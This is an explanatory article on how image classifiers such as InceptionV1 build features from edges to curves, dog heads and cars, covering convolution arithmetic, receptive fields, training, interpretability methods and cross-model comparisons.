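# How image classifiers build features layer by layer, and why their parts combine into odd composites

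## What does an image classifier compute?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label for what it shows, such as "Siberian husky" or "fire engine". For more than a decade, the good ones have been deep neural networks, which do simple arithmetic in a long series of layers, each computing its numbers from those of the layer before. Engineers choose how the layers are arranged, but training on labelled photographs sets the weights, the millions of numbers that determine what each layer responds to. People therefore have to find out after training what the middle layers respond to.

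An image classifier's features, the properties of an image that parts of the network respond to, can look strange. Suppose a network correctly labels a photo "dog", and a researcher traces the label back to the features behind it. The researcher then has a computer generate a feature visualization, a picture that strongly activates one of those features. The picture looks like half a squirrel's face, though there was no squirrel in the photo. Making sense of this hypothetical result takes only a working knowledge of how the network gets from the photo to the label, which is mostly multiplication and addition.

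### From pixels to activations

Much of the close study of such features has used InceptionV1, a network that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, or 150,528 numbers in all. It produces 1,000 numbers, one for each label it can give.

Most of the work in between is convolution. A convolution is a small set of weights, covering for instance a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, that slides over the image. At each stop the network multiplies every value in the patch by the weight at the same place, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. If the total is negative, a last step called ReLU (for "rectified linear unit") replaces it with zero. For a patch holding the values x₁ to xₙ, with weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b:

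a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the activation of one unit. A unit, often called a "neuron" in the literature, is one number that a layer computes at one position in the image. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the weights as a neuroscientist might, with the earlier unit exciting the later one through a positive weight and inhibiting it through a negative weight.

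For example, a unit can detect a vertical edge in a 3×3 patch with weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 in the right, and a bias of zero. If the left column of the image patch is dark (0) and the right is bright (1), the total is 3. On an evenly grey wall, the two sides cancel and the total is 0. An edge that runs from bright to dark gives −3, which ReLU turns into 0. If only two of the three rows contain the dark-to-bright edge and the third is uniform, the unit still outputs 2. With a bias of −2, the full edge would give 1 and the partial edge 0. Training sets the biases along with the weights, so it also determines how strongly the unit responds to a partial match.

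Without a nonlinear step such as ReLU between them, twenty layers could compute nothing that a single layer could not, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

Because the same weights are applied across the whole image, an edge detector works equally well everywhere in it. A detector applied this way is called a channel. InceptionV1's first layer has 64 channels, each with a grid of 112 by 112 units. Its weights move two pixels at a time (a stride of 2), which halves the grid's width and height. Later layers take as input the activations of all the channels in the layer below, instead of colours. A 3×3 unit with 64 input channels therefore adds up 576 products, and it can respond to a particular arrangement of edges as readily as the first layer responds to an arrangement of light and dark. Olah and colleagues call a set of features, together with the weights that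 connect them, a circuit.

Pooling layers sit between some of the convolutions and have no weights. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small window, separately for each channel. If an eye moves by a pixel or two, the pooled output often stays about the same. That is useful, but it loses some precision about where the eye was. Szegedy and colleagues mention that people worried about this loss, but point out that networks with max pooling had done well at locating objects and estimating human poses.

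### How much of the image one unit can draw on

A unit's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it. For a unit in the first 3×3 layer, this region is a square 3 pixels wide. A unit in a second 3×3 layer takes input from a 3×3 block of first-layer units, whose overlapping receptive fields span a square 5 pixels wide. In a third such layer, the width is 7 pixels.

Receptive fields grow faster when earlier layers have a stride greater than 1. If the first of the three layers moves two pixels at a time, its units still span 3 pixels, but neighbours in its output are two pixels apart, so each later layer adds 4 pixels instead of 2. The receptive fields become 3, 7 and 11 pixels wide. In general, a layer with a patch k units wide adds (k − 1) times the product of all the strides before it. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) explains the mathematics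 and comes with software that does the calculations.

In InceptionV1 the fields grow much faster, because it has several stride-2 steps and some wider patches. Most of the network consists of nine blocks called Inception modules. Each module runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions and a pooling step side by side on the same input, then stacks all their channels into one output. Extra 1×1 convolutions reduce the number of channels before the 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions to save computation. Szegedy and colleagues number the modules from 3a to 5b, but researchers who study the network's features usually write mixed3a to mixed5b, as in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019). The grid and channel figures here come from Szegedy and colleagues, and the receptive fields follow from the rule above, applied to the widest path through each module.

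| Layer | Grid | Channels | Receptive field (pixels across) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112×112 | 64 | 7 |
| 3×3 convolution | 56×56 | 192 | 19 |
| mixed3a | 28×28 | 256 | 59 |
| mixed3b | 28×28 | 480 | 91 |
| mixed4a | 14×14 | 512 | 171 |
| mixed4b | 14×14 | 512 | 235 |
| mixed4c | 14×14 | 512 | 299 |
| mixed4d | 14×14 | 528 | 363 |
| mixed4e | 14×14 | 832 | 427 |
| mixed5a | 7×7 | 832 | 587 |
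| mixed5b | 7×7 | 1,024 | 715 |

From mixed4b on, the receptive field is wider than the image, so a unit halfway up the network can in theory be affected by nearly all of it. But Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the influence of the pixels follows a bell curve, strong at the centre and fading outwards, and that the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. A unit in mixed4b may well depend mainly on a patch big enough for an eye and an ear, and hardly at all on the rest of the animal.

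### From activations to a label

InceptionV1's mixed5b layer outputs a 7×7 grid with 1,024 activations at each position. The network then averages each channel over the 49 positions, which leaves 1,024 numbers. The average doesn't depend on where in the grid a channel was active.

The last layer with weights is linear. For each of the 1,000 classes it multiplies the 1,024 averages by that class's own weights and adds up the products. The total is the class's logit, its score, which can be negative because no ReLU follows. A final formula, softmax, turns the logits z₁ to z₁₀₀₀ into probabilities that add up to one:

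pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀))

With just three classes, and logits of 4 for Siberian husky, 3 for malamute and 0 for fox squirrel, the probabilities are about 72%, 27% and 1%. Raising only the husky's logit by one point increases its probability to 88%. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so raising all three by one point leaves the probabilities unchanged. A feature therefore raises a label's probability only to the extent that it raises that label's logit more than the other labels' logits.

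The logit is a sum over mixed5b activations, so anyone with the weights can calculate exactly how much each channel contributed at each position. Activations in earlier layers pass through other layers and their ReLUs before reaching the logit, so *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* uses a linear approximation of their effect. The squirrel-like feature of the puzzle would be one term in a very long sum if it were in mixed5b, and would feed into many such terms if it were in an earlier layer.

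### What training adjusts

Training starts with random weights. The network processes a labelled photo and assigns a probability to the correct label. The training program then computes the loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability, so a lower probability gives a larger loss. The program uses calculus to find which direction to change each weight in every layer to reduce the loss, and changes all the weights slightly in those directions. It repeats this with more photos until the network's predictions stop improving.

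The loss depends on nothing about the photo's content except its label. It has no term for ears or snouts, and no penalty for an intermediate feature that a person would call a squirrel. Training sets every filter in InceptionV1, which Szegedy and colleagues contrast with an earlier model, inspired by the primate visual cortex, whose designers fixed its filters by hand. During training, they also attached two small classifiers to the middle of the network, at 4a and 4d, to strengthen the signal that reached the lower layers. These classifiers, which they removed afterwards, predicted the same 1,000 labels, so they didn't provide labels for animal parts either.

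Parts of the training method probably also favour evidence that comes in pieces. Szegedy and colleagues found that training on random crops covering 8% to 100% of the picture worked very well. A small crop of a husky may show one ear and some fur, but it is still labelled "Siberian husky". They also used dropout, which sets a random share of units to zero at each training step. In InceptionV1, it applies to 40% of the 1,024 averages just before the final layer. If a label depended on a single channel, dropout would often remove the evidence for it, so training favours spreading the evidence over many channels.

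The photos came from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million pictures sorted by the nouns they illustrate. Researchers generally train on the subset from its annual competition, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes in detail. This subset has 1,000 classes and, in the version fixed in 2012, 1,281,167 training images. The images came from Flickr and other search engines, and paid online workers checked them. Each image has exactly one label, even if it shows other things too.

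For 2012 the organisers also replaced 90 of the classes with dog breeds, to test finer distinctions. This brought the total to 118 breeds, not the 120 that Russakovsky and colleagues report. In WekaDeeplearning4j's *IMAGENET 1000 Class List*, the breeds run without a gap from number 151, Chihuahua, to number 268, Mexican hairless. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also gives 118, leaving aside the wolves, foxes and wild dogs, which have their own classes. The only tree squirrel is the fox squirrel. There is no class for "dog", so "dog" in the puzzle is shorthand for some breed, or for the probabilities of all the breeds added together.

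*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) objects that a dataset with more than a tenth of its content in dog breeds may reflect the outlook of dog owners better than human experience in general. The emphasis on dogs also matters for studying features, because telling similar breeds apart takes fine detail about fur, ears and muzzles. Szegedy and colleagues used one such pair, the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog, to show how hard the task is. Olah and colleagues found many units in InceptionV1 that respond to dogs and their parts.

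### Where the design came from and what is in use now

The layered design goes back to the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel. Around 1960, they found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges at a particular angle, and others that tolerate a shift in the edge's position. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built artificial versions of both kinds into a layered network called the neocognitron. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network to read handwritten postal codes, with all its weights learned from examples.

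InceptionV1 is also called GoogLeNet, in homage to LeCun's early network LeNet. It won the ImageNet classification contest in 2014. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses for 6.67% of the test images, compared with 16.4% for the 2012 winner when trained only on the contest's data. The 6.67% figure came from combining seven networks and 144 crops of each image, while a single network with a single crop had an error rate of 10.07%. Newer models have long since surpassed InceptionV1, but researchers still study it because it is small enough to examine unit by unit.

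Convolutional networks remain in use, particularly where computing power is limited, but many of the leading vision systems, including the image-reading parts of large multimodal models, now rely on vision transformers, which Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced in 2020. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, which makes 196 patches for an image the size of InceptionV1's. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for the patch's position. Then, in every layer, attention updates each patch with a weighted mix of all the others. Attention computes these weights from what the patches contain, whereas a convolution applies the same weights to every image. A patch in one corner can affect a patch in the opposite corner in the first layer, where a unit in InceptionV1 spans only 7 pixels. A vision transformer used as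 a classifier still ends in a linear layer, logits and a softmax.

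## What do the units in each layer respond to?

All the units in a channel share the same weights, so researchers study a network channel by channel. Many papers call a whole channel a "unit" or "neuron". Researchers have sorted the 1,056 channels in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families by what each channel appears to detect. They spent months on one family but only a few minutes on many other channels, so some of these classifications are much better supported than others.

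### From edges to dog heads

Most channels in the first convolution, conv2d0, respond to edges at a particular angle or to contrasts between colours, such as blue against yellow. These two kinds make up 85% of the channels, according to Dynamically Typed, a newsletter that summarized the catalogue.

The next layer, conv2d1, is a 1×1 convolution with 64 channels. Some of these channels add up the outputs of several edge detectors, including pairs that detect the same edge with light and dark swapped. These channels' responses hardly depend on which side of the edge is darker or exactly where it runs, much like those of the position-tolerant cells that Hubel and Wiesel found in cats.

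About a quarter of the channels in conv2d2 respond to a single longer line. Others respond to corners, tiny curves or simple textures, and one responds to a very small circle. These shape detectors also respond moderately to incomplete versions of their shapes, just as a vertical-edge detector with a bias of zero responds to an edge that fills only two of its three rows.

In mixed3a, the textures are more elaborate, and some channels detect triangles and small circles. One channel responds to the absence of colour because almost all its large weights are negative and come from colour detectors. The channels of mixed3b include detectors for object boundaries, spirals, parted fur and eyes, and crude detectors for very small heads. Many channels in this layer are hard to describe briefly. Some seem to partly detect an animal's body part but also respond to many other things.

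*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen channels in mixed3a that respond to an unexpected pattern, fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other. The photos that activate them often show a sharp object against a blurred background, such as a hummingbird's head feathers, but the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen also activates them. When the researchers rotated artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, each channel responded to a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen covered the full circle. All of them draw on the same two groups of conv2d2 channels, one for fine textures and one for coarse, with weights of opposite sign on the two sides.

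These detectors are useful mainly for finding where one object ends and another begins. Of the 20 channels in mixed3b most strongly connected to them, eight detect some kind of boundary. Entezari and Bair (2019) had already found similar units in AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, while following up on blur-selective cells in the macaque cortex. The AlexNet units respond to boundaries between sharp and blurred regions.

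In mixed4a, the features start to look more like objects than shapes. The photos that activate its channel 406 show the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, though the channel at first seems to be a curve detector with some confusing extra responses. A channel in mixed4c responds to cars, with positive weights for windows in the upper part of its field and for wheels in the lower part. Other channels respond to floppy ears, and Olah and colleagues describe one that responds to dog heads facing in any direction. The photos that activate it show dog heads, but the picture that optimization generates for it has a geometry no real dog could have.

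### How researchers found this out

A filter in the first layer has weights for red, green and blue, so it can be displayed as a small colour picture, but filters in later layers have weights for the previous layer's channels, which aren't colours. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus ran a network backwards to show what these later layers respond to. They picked one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero. To undo each max pooling step, they put the values back in the positions of the largest activations, which they had recorded on the forward pass. They then applied ReLU and flipped versions of the layer's filters, and continued layer by layer down to the pixels. The result looks like a fragment of the original photo in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out.

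They did this for the nine strongest activations of many channels, in an eight-layer network much like AlexNet. Layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 responded to text and to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 had channels for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had channels for whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varied poses. The nine image patches for one layer-5 channel seemed to have little in common until the projections showed that the channel was responding to the grass in the background.

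Zeiler and Fergus also checked that the projections showed the parts of the image that activated the channel. They slid a grey square over a photo, and the channel's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region the projection had identified. In another test, they masked the same part of the face in five photos of dogs. Masking an eye or the nose changed the layer-5 activations more consistently across the five photos than masking random parts did, which suggests that the network represents the same part similarly in different dogs.

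All this still relied on a person looking at a handful of images and deciding what they had in common. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the decision. They assembled a set of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours to scenes, most of them outlined pixel by pixel. For each channel, they marked the places where its activation was in its own top 0.5%, then measured how well the marked area matched the outline of each concept:

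IoU = (area both marked and labelled) / (area marked, labelled or both)

IoU stands for "intersection over union". A channel counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04, which is a lenient threshold. If the marks and the concept each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of only 80 pixels gives a score of 80/1,920, or about 0.042. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not how the networks rank.

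A follow-up paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), sorts the channels that human raters had found interpretable into types and counts each type. These counts are for the five convolutional layers of a version of AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, such as kitchens and coasts, instead of objects.

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
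|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All channels | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Interpretable | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

Object channels rise from 2% of the first layer to 45% of the last, while colour channels fall from 38% to 5%. The labels on the two "object" channels in conv1 are doubtful, because a unit there covers only 11 by 11 pixels, far too few to take in an object. The labels describe what a channel's activity coincides with, which may not be what causes it. The automatic labels were also less reliable in the early layers. Raters accepted 37% of them in conv1 and 71% in conv5.

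The training task affects what the channels detect. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) compared a network trained on ImageNet with one trained on scenes. The ImageNet network had more channels for parts of objects, peaking around conv4, while the scene network had more for whole objects, even though its training labels didn't include any. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) found the same progression from parts to objects in VGG-16, a deeper network also trained on scenes. Channels in its last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes and 22 kinds of part, compared with 28 and 25 two layers earlier. When Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet without dropout, they got more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

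Bau and colleagues also tested whether single channels are easier to interpret than random directions, which are random weighted combinations of a layer's channels. Earlier researchers had thought the two were equally interpretable. Bau and colleagues used a rotation to replace the 256 channels of conv5 with 256 random combinations of them. The rotation loses no information, so a later layer with adjusted weights could still produce exactly the same answers, but the combinations matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Individual channels therefore match human concepts far better than random directions do, although a meaningful direction need not be a single channel.

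### Do curve detectors detect curves?

Hardly anyone doubts that networks have edge detectors, but many researchers doubt that they have detectors for ears or faces. Curve detectors fall in between, so Olah and colleagues used them as a test case. The curve detectors in layer mixed3b respond to arcs with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each channel responds most to a different orientation. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these channels detect curves.

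Four of the arguments are about how the channels behave:

- Feature visualization reliably produces curves. The optimization adds things to the picture only because they increase the activation, so the curves must be a cause of it.
- The ImageNet photos that activate a channel strongly contain curves at the expected angle. In those that activate it moderately, the curves tend to be less perfect or at a slightly different angle.
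- The channels respond as expected to artificial curves with varying angles, curvatures and backgrounds, and don't respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
- When the researchers rotate a photo that activates one channel, its response fades and the response of the channel with the next orientation grows.

The other three come from the weights:

- The weights that feed into a curve detector amount to a readable method for finding curves.
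- The later channels that use its output respond to things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
- The researchers set all the weights of a replacement by hand, following their own account of how the detectors work, and it behaved much like the original.

The hand-written replacement is perhaps the most persuasive evidence, because one based on a badly mistaken account would probably have behaved differently. But Olah and colleagues accept that something else might activate the channels rarely or weakly, and they don't understand the role of many small weights.

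Weak activations are common, which makes it harder to tell what a unit responds to. Channel 379 in mixed3b is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly. A researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the channel. By an estimate based on those labels, curves and imperfect curves account for about 55% of its total activation. Some of the remainder came from faint curves that the researcher had missed, and some may be noise. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve can also shift the channel's activation by several standard deviations.

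Some curve orientations have no channel of their own. Gorton (2024) investigated these gaps in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* using a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that learns to describe a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a set larger than the number of channels. Some of the directions it found respond to curves at the missing orientations. Gorton also looked at channel 359, which responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split this channel mainly into three directions, one for each angle and one for both. The direction for both shrank when Gorton made the autoencoder use fewer directions at a time. The evidence for curve detection has held up well, but the individual channels don't account for all the curve features.

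### Object detectors, or textures that go with objects?

According to Olah and colleagues, sceptics think that networks respond mainly to textures, local structure or patterns too faint for people to notice, and that researchers have misread many of the channels that seem meaningful. A channel that looks like a dog detector might really detect dog fur. Photos of dogs nearly always show fur, so researchers can't tell which of the two a channel detects by looking at the photos that activate it most.

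If the nine patches for the grass channel that Zeiler and Fergus found had all happened to show dogs on lawns, it would have been easy to mistake the channel for a dog detector. Network Dissection can also mislabel channels, because it only measures overlap. Its best match for channel 372 in mixed3b is "cat", but the channel appears to detect whiskers pointing left.

Olah and colleagues reply that, after thousands of hours studying individual neurons, they are convinced that most are understandable, and that tests like those for curves also work for more complex features. I think examining a neuron's weights would show if it were only detecting texture.

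The car channel in mixed4c has positive weights for windows positioned above those for wheels, an arrangement that a detector for car-like texture would not need. For the dog-head channel, the evidence is mostly the generated picture, the photos and the weights, since Olah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the other tests take much more work for complex features. This evidence is reasonable but weaker than the evidence for curves. It also leaves open how much the network's final answers depend on texture, which experiments with altered photos address more directly.

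### Do different networks learn the same features?

By 2020, Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several networks, including AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They had also seen some low-level features in networks trained on scenes. They called this evidence anecdotal, and pointed out that similar activations don't prove that two networks have the same feature, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same photos.

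*High-Low Frequency Detectors* dealt with this problem for one family. It found counterparts in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. In AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3, the detectors were also built as they are in InceptionV1, with a fine-texture component on one side and a coarse-texture component on the other, which a mere correlation between different features would not explain.

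Later studies cover many more features but rely on comparing responses across models. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) found matching units in eight models with different designs and training tasks, three of which generate images instead of analysing them. The shared concepts included contours, object parts and colours. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), Dravid, Bahri and colleagues measured how the number of matches changes as models grow. They ran the same images through two models and matched two channels if each one's responses correlated most strongly with the other's.

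In vision models with about 80 million to 5 billion parameters, the number of matches grew roughly as the number of channels raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. If the power is 0.6, a model with ten times as many channels has about four times as many matches, so the share of channels with a match falls to about 40% of what it was. Larger models therefore have more matches, but a growing majority of their channels have none. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend.

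Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 models without relying on single channels. They used each model's activations just before its output to find which of 22,248 photos it represented as similar, and summarized those similarities with 50 dimensions. They scored how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, while repeated runs on a single model typically reached about 0.84. Among 64 models trained on the same ImageNet task, whether a model was a convolutional network or a transformer made no significant difference.

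People failed to find a common theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. A catalogue that lists mainly the features people can name will therefore probably make networks look more alike than they are. Mahner and colleagues call the convergence "far from complete".

### What changes with depth in a vision transformer?

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) contains the most thorough catalogue of features in transformers. The researchers annotated about 6,600 features, 200 per layer, in three models: one trained on labels, one trained to match images with text (CLIP) and one trained on images alone (DINOv2). They found the features with sparse autoencoders, because single units in vision transformers respond to unrelated things even more often than those in convolutional networks. In a blind comparison, both the researchers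 and 16 students without expertise in the field found these features easier to interpret than single units, in every layer.

The progression is similar to InceptionV1's. Early layers respond to colours and lines, and later ones increasingly to parts and objects. For example, a feature in layer 5 responds to the foreheads of various animals. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with features for vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects, among other things. The researchers cross-checked their labels but acknowledge that labelling is subjective. The comparison with InceptionV1 is approximate because its catalogue lists channels, while this one lists directions.

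There are curve detectors here too, including a set in the second layer that covers all angles. The researchers traced back a more complex curve detector and found that it was built from simpler curves, lines and colour contrasts, as in InceptionV1.

The clearest differences come from the way a transformer cuts up the image. One first-layer feature responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits within a single patch. A convolution largely avoids this problem because it moves across the image in small steps. Other features respond to a particular row, column or patch, whatever the image shows there. They depend on the position code that the transformer adds to each patch, which InceptionV1 doesn't have. In later layers, these position features become more diffuse.

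The researchers also followed the most important features from layer to layer for individual photos. For a Granny Smith apple, the features up to layer 5 responded mainly to green. Features for round shapes appeared by layer 6 and for round fruit by layer 8, and layer 9 had one specifically for Granny Smiths. For a freight car, the features included containers and wheels, but also graffiti, which often appears on freight cars in ImageNet. The researchers removed misleading features like this one for seven classes. The model then got better at telling real members of a class from images with only the misleading feature. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while its ImageNet accuracy went from 84.9% to 84.8%.

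## How does one layer build its features from the last?

Each layer in InceptionV1 passes on a grid of activations for each channel, rather than a decision such as "there is a wheel here". The activations are large where the image matches the channel's feature well and small or zero where it doesn't. Each unit in the next convolution combines them with the same kind of weighted sum and ReLU that the first layer applies to pixels. The network gets from edges to dog heads using only this operation and pooling.

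### A car detector on paper

Suppose that one channel responds to wheels and another to car windows. A unit in the next layer takes input from both, at positions above and below the centre of its patch, and its activation is:

car = max(0, 0.9 × wheel below + 0.7 × window above − 0.6 × wheel above − 1.0)

The weights are invented, but InceptionV1 performs the same calculation. Wheels below and windows above excite the unit, and a wheel above inhibits it.

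| Scene | Wheel below | Window above | Wheel above | Total | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car from the side | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wheel without a window | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Faint wheel, window | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Window alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Wheel above, nothing else | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2.2 | 0 |
| Lower car on a transporter | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The unit still responds to a partial match. A wheel with no window above it, which might belong to a bicycle, gives 0.8, more than half the activation for a car. A fainter wheel (1) under a clearer window (about 1.3) also gives 0.8, so a later unit would need other channels to tell the two cases apart.

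With a bias of −2.0, the unit would output 0 for the wheel alone and 0.5 for the whole car, so it would come close to requiring both parts. But it would also output 0 for a car whose windows are hidden by a hedge. Training photos often show only part of an object, so there is no reason to expect training to make every unit this strict.

Real units grade their inputs in much the same way. Curve detectors respond more weakly to imperfect curves, and *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) shows that this grading continues below zero. Before ReLU, channel 379 of mixed3b gave values near zero for most straight lines and its most negative values for arcs turned more than 45 degrees away from its preferred angle. The researchers also tested corners made of two straight lines. The channel responded when either line ran along the path of its preferred curve, and its strongest response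 grew as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc.

Because the total is a sum of mixed3a activations, each multiplied by its weight, the researchers could also check which terms contributed most. Curves activate channel 379, even though many of the photos that activate it most strongly show clocks. When the researchers generated pictures of the features with the largest products for these photos, the pictures showed curves.

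### Large curves from small ones

InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four consecutive layers, from conv2d2 to mixed4a. Those in conv2d2 respond to small nested arcs, or to a line with shorter lines sticking out of it at right angles. Those in mixed3a respond to single arcs and, weakly, to the same arcs turned by 180 degrees. The detectors in mixed3b are built mainly from these smaller curve detectors and from line detectors, and no longer respond weakly to the turned arc.

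The weights between a curve channel in mixed3a and one in mixed3b form a 5×5 grid, with one weight for each relative position. Olah and colleagues found that when both channels respond most strongly to the same orientation, strong positive weights lie along an arc, with small negative or zero weights around it. This makes sense because a long, gentle arc looks like a short arc at every point along its length. The mixed3b unit adds up the evidence for short arcs at each place where the long one would run.

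When the mixed3a channel responds most strongly to the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, so an arc that bends the wrong way lowers the total. This inhibition probably explains why the second response disappears in mixed3b.

If the small curve and the arc differ slightly in orientation, the positive weights are often stronger at the end of the arc where the small curve fits better. Across the family of mixed3b detectors, the whole pattern of weights rotates with the preferred angle. The network learned this symmetry only from labelled photos, without anyone building it in.

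This picture is slightly simplified. Many of these units receive their input through a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels. Olah and colleagues multiplied its weights by those of the larger convolution, ignoring the ReLU between them.

### Dog heads facing left and right

A dog's head looks quite different from its left and right sides, but the label is the same. In a circuit spanning four layers of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found one set of channels that responds to heads facing left and a mirrored set that responds to heads facing right. The two sets remain separate over three layers, and at each step the channels for one direction inhibit those for the other. Later channels then take positive input from both sets and respond to a head facing either way. A network could also handle both views more simply, by adding up eyes, fur and snouts wherever they appear and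 ignoring their arrangement.

Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases". A small invented example shows what the inhibition adds. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head:

left = max(0, l − r), right = max(0, r − l), head = left + right

A dog facing left might give l = 3 and r = 1, so the result is 2. A dog facing right gives the same result with the values swapped. A jumble of parts with l = 2 and r = 2 gives 0. A unit that only added l and r would output 4 in all three cases. This is why Olah and colleagues compare the circuit to XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

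The positions of the weights also matter. Some channels respond to a head together with a neck, and the head excites them only if it is on the correct side of the neck. Where the two paths join, the positive weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so the snout ends up at the same point in both cases.

The real circuit is less strict than the example, because parts of heads also influence the later head detectors through more direct connections that skip the left and right paths. So even a jumble of dog parts can provide some evidence for a head.

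Later work with a different method found similar features. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes some directions in mixed4b that respond to animals facing left and others that respond to animals facing right. These directions are mainly in the module's 5×5 branch, whose convolution covers a wider patch than any other in the module and so can compare positions over a larger area.

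### Windows above wheels

The car channel in mixed4c resembles the invented unit most closely, with its weights for windows above those for wheels. A single weighted sum reflects both which parts are present and roughly how they are arranged. In this part of the network, neighbouring grid positions are 16 pixels apart and no patch is more than five positions high, so "above" and "below" differ by at most 64 pixels in a 224-pixel image. A small car in the distance would fit within one or two positions, so the weights could capture little of how its parts are arranged.

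The car circuit also shows that a layer doesn't always make features purer. The next layer spreads the car feature over several channels that respond mainly to other things, especially dogs, rather than keeping a dedicated car channel.

### Rewriting a circuit and removing a part

A plausible explanation of a network's weights can still be wrong, so researchers have tested their explanations by changing the network. The most demanding test replaced the curve detectors with a hand-written version. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that this version's responses to drawn curves were similar to InceptionV1's across a range of sizes and angles. Olah says in the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that the artificial version has hundreds of neurons over five layers, and that a small Python program filled in their weights.

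The match shows that the method the researchers describe is enough to detect curves, but the small weights they left out might still matter in the original, for instance when curves are faint or backgrounds are unusual.

Olah reports that when the researchers removed InceptionV1's detector for a right-facing dog head and neck, the network misclassified animals facing right. If the network simply added up eyes, fur and snouts, it would have no such detector, and damage to the head features should affect animals facing either way about equally. The talk presents this result as a demonstration, without an error rate, so it supports the existence of separate paths but is little evidence of how much the network depends on them.

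These tests cover a small part of one network. Olah estimated in the same talk that the researchers understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with much better coverage in the early layers. More recent methods, such as the one in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024), search for circuits automatically.

### What happens when layers can be skipped?

In InceptionV1, each module receives only the output of the one before. Residual networks, which Kaiming He and colleagues introduced in 2015, work differently. They consist of blocks of a few layers each, and a skip connection adds the block's input to whatever the block computes:

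output = x + F(x)

A residual block adds its output, F(x), to its input, so the input passes through unchanged if F(x) is zero. The running total is often called the residual stream. A feature from an early block can reach a much later one without any layer in between recomputing it. Vision transformers also have skip connections, so this matters for most current vision models.

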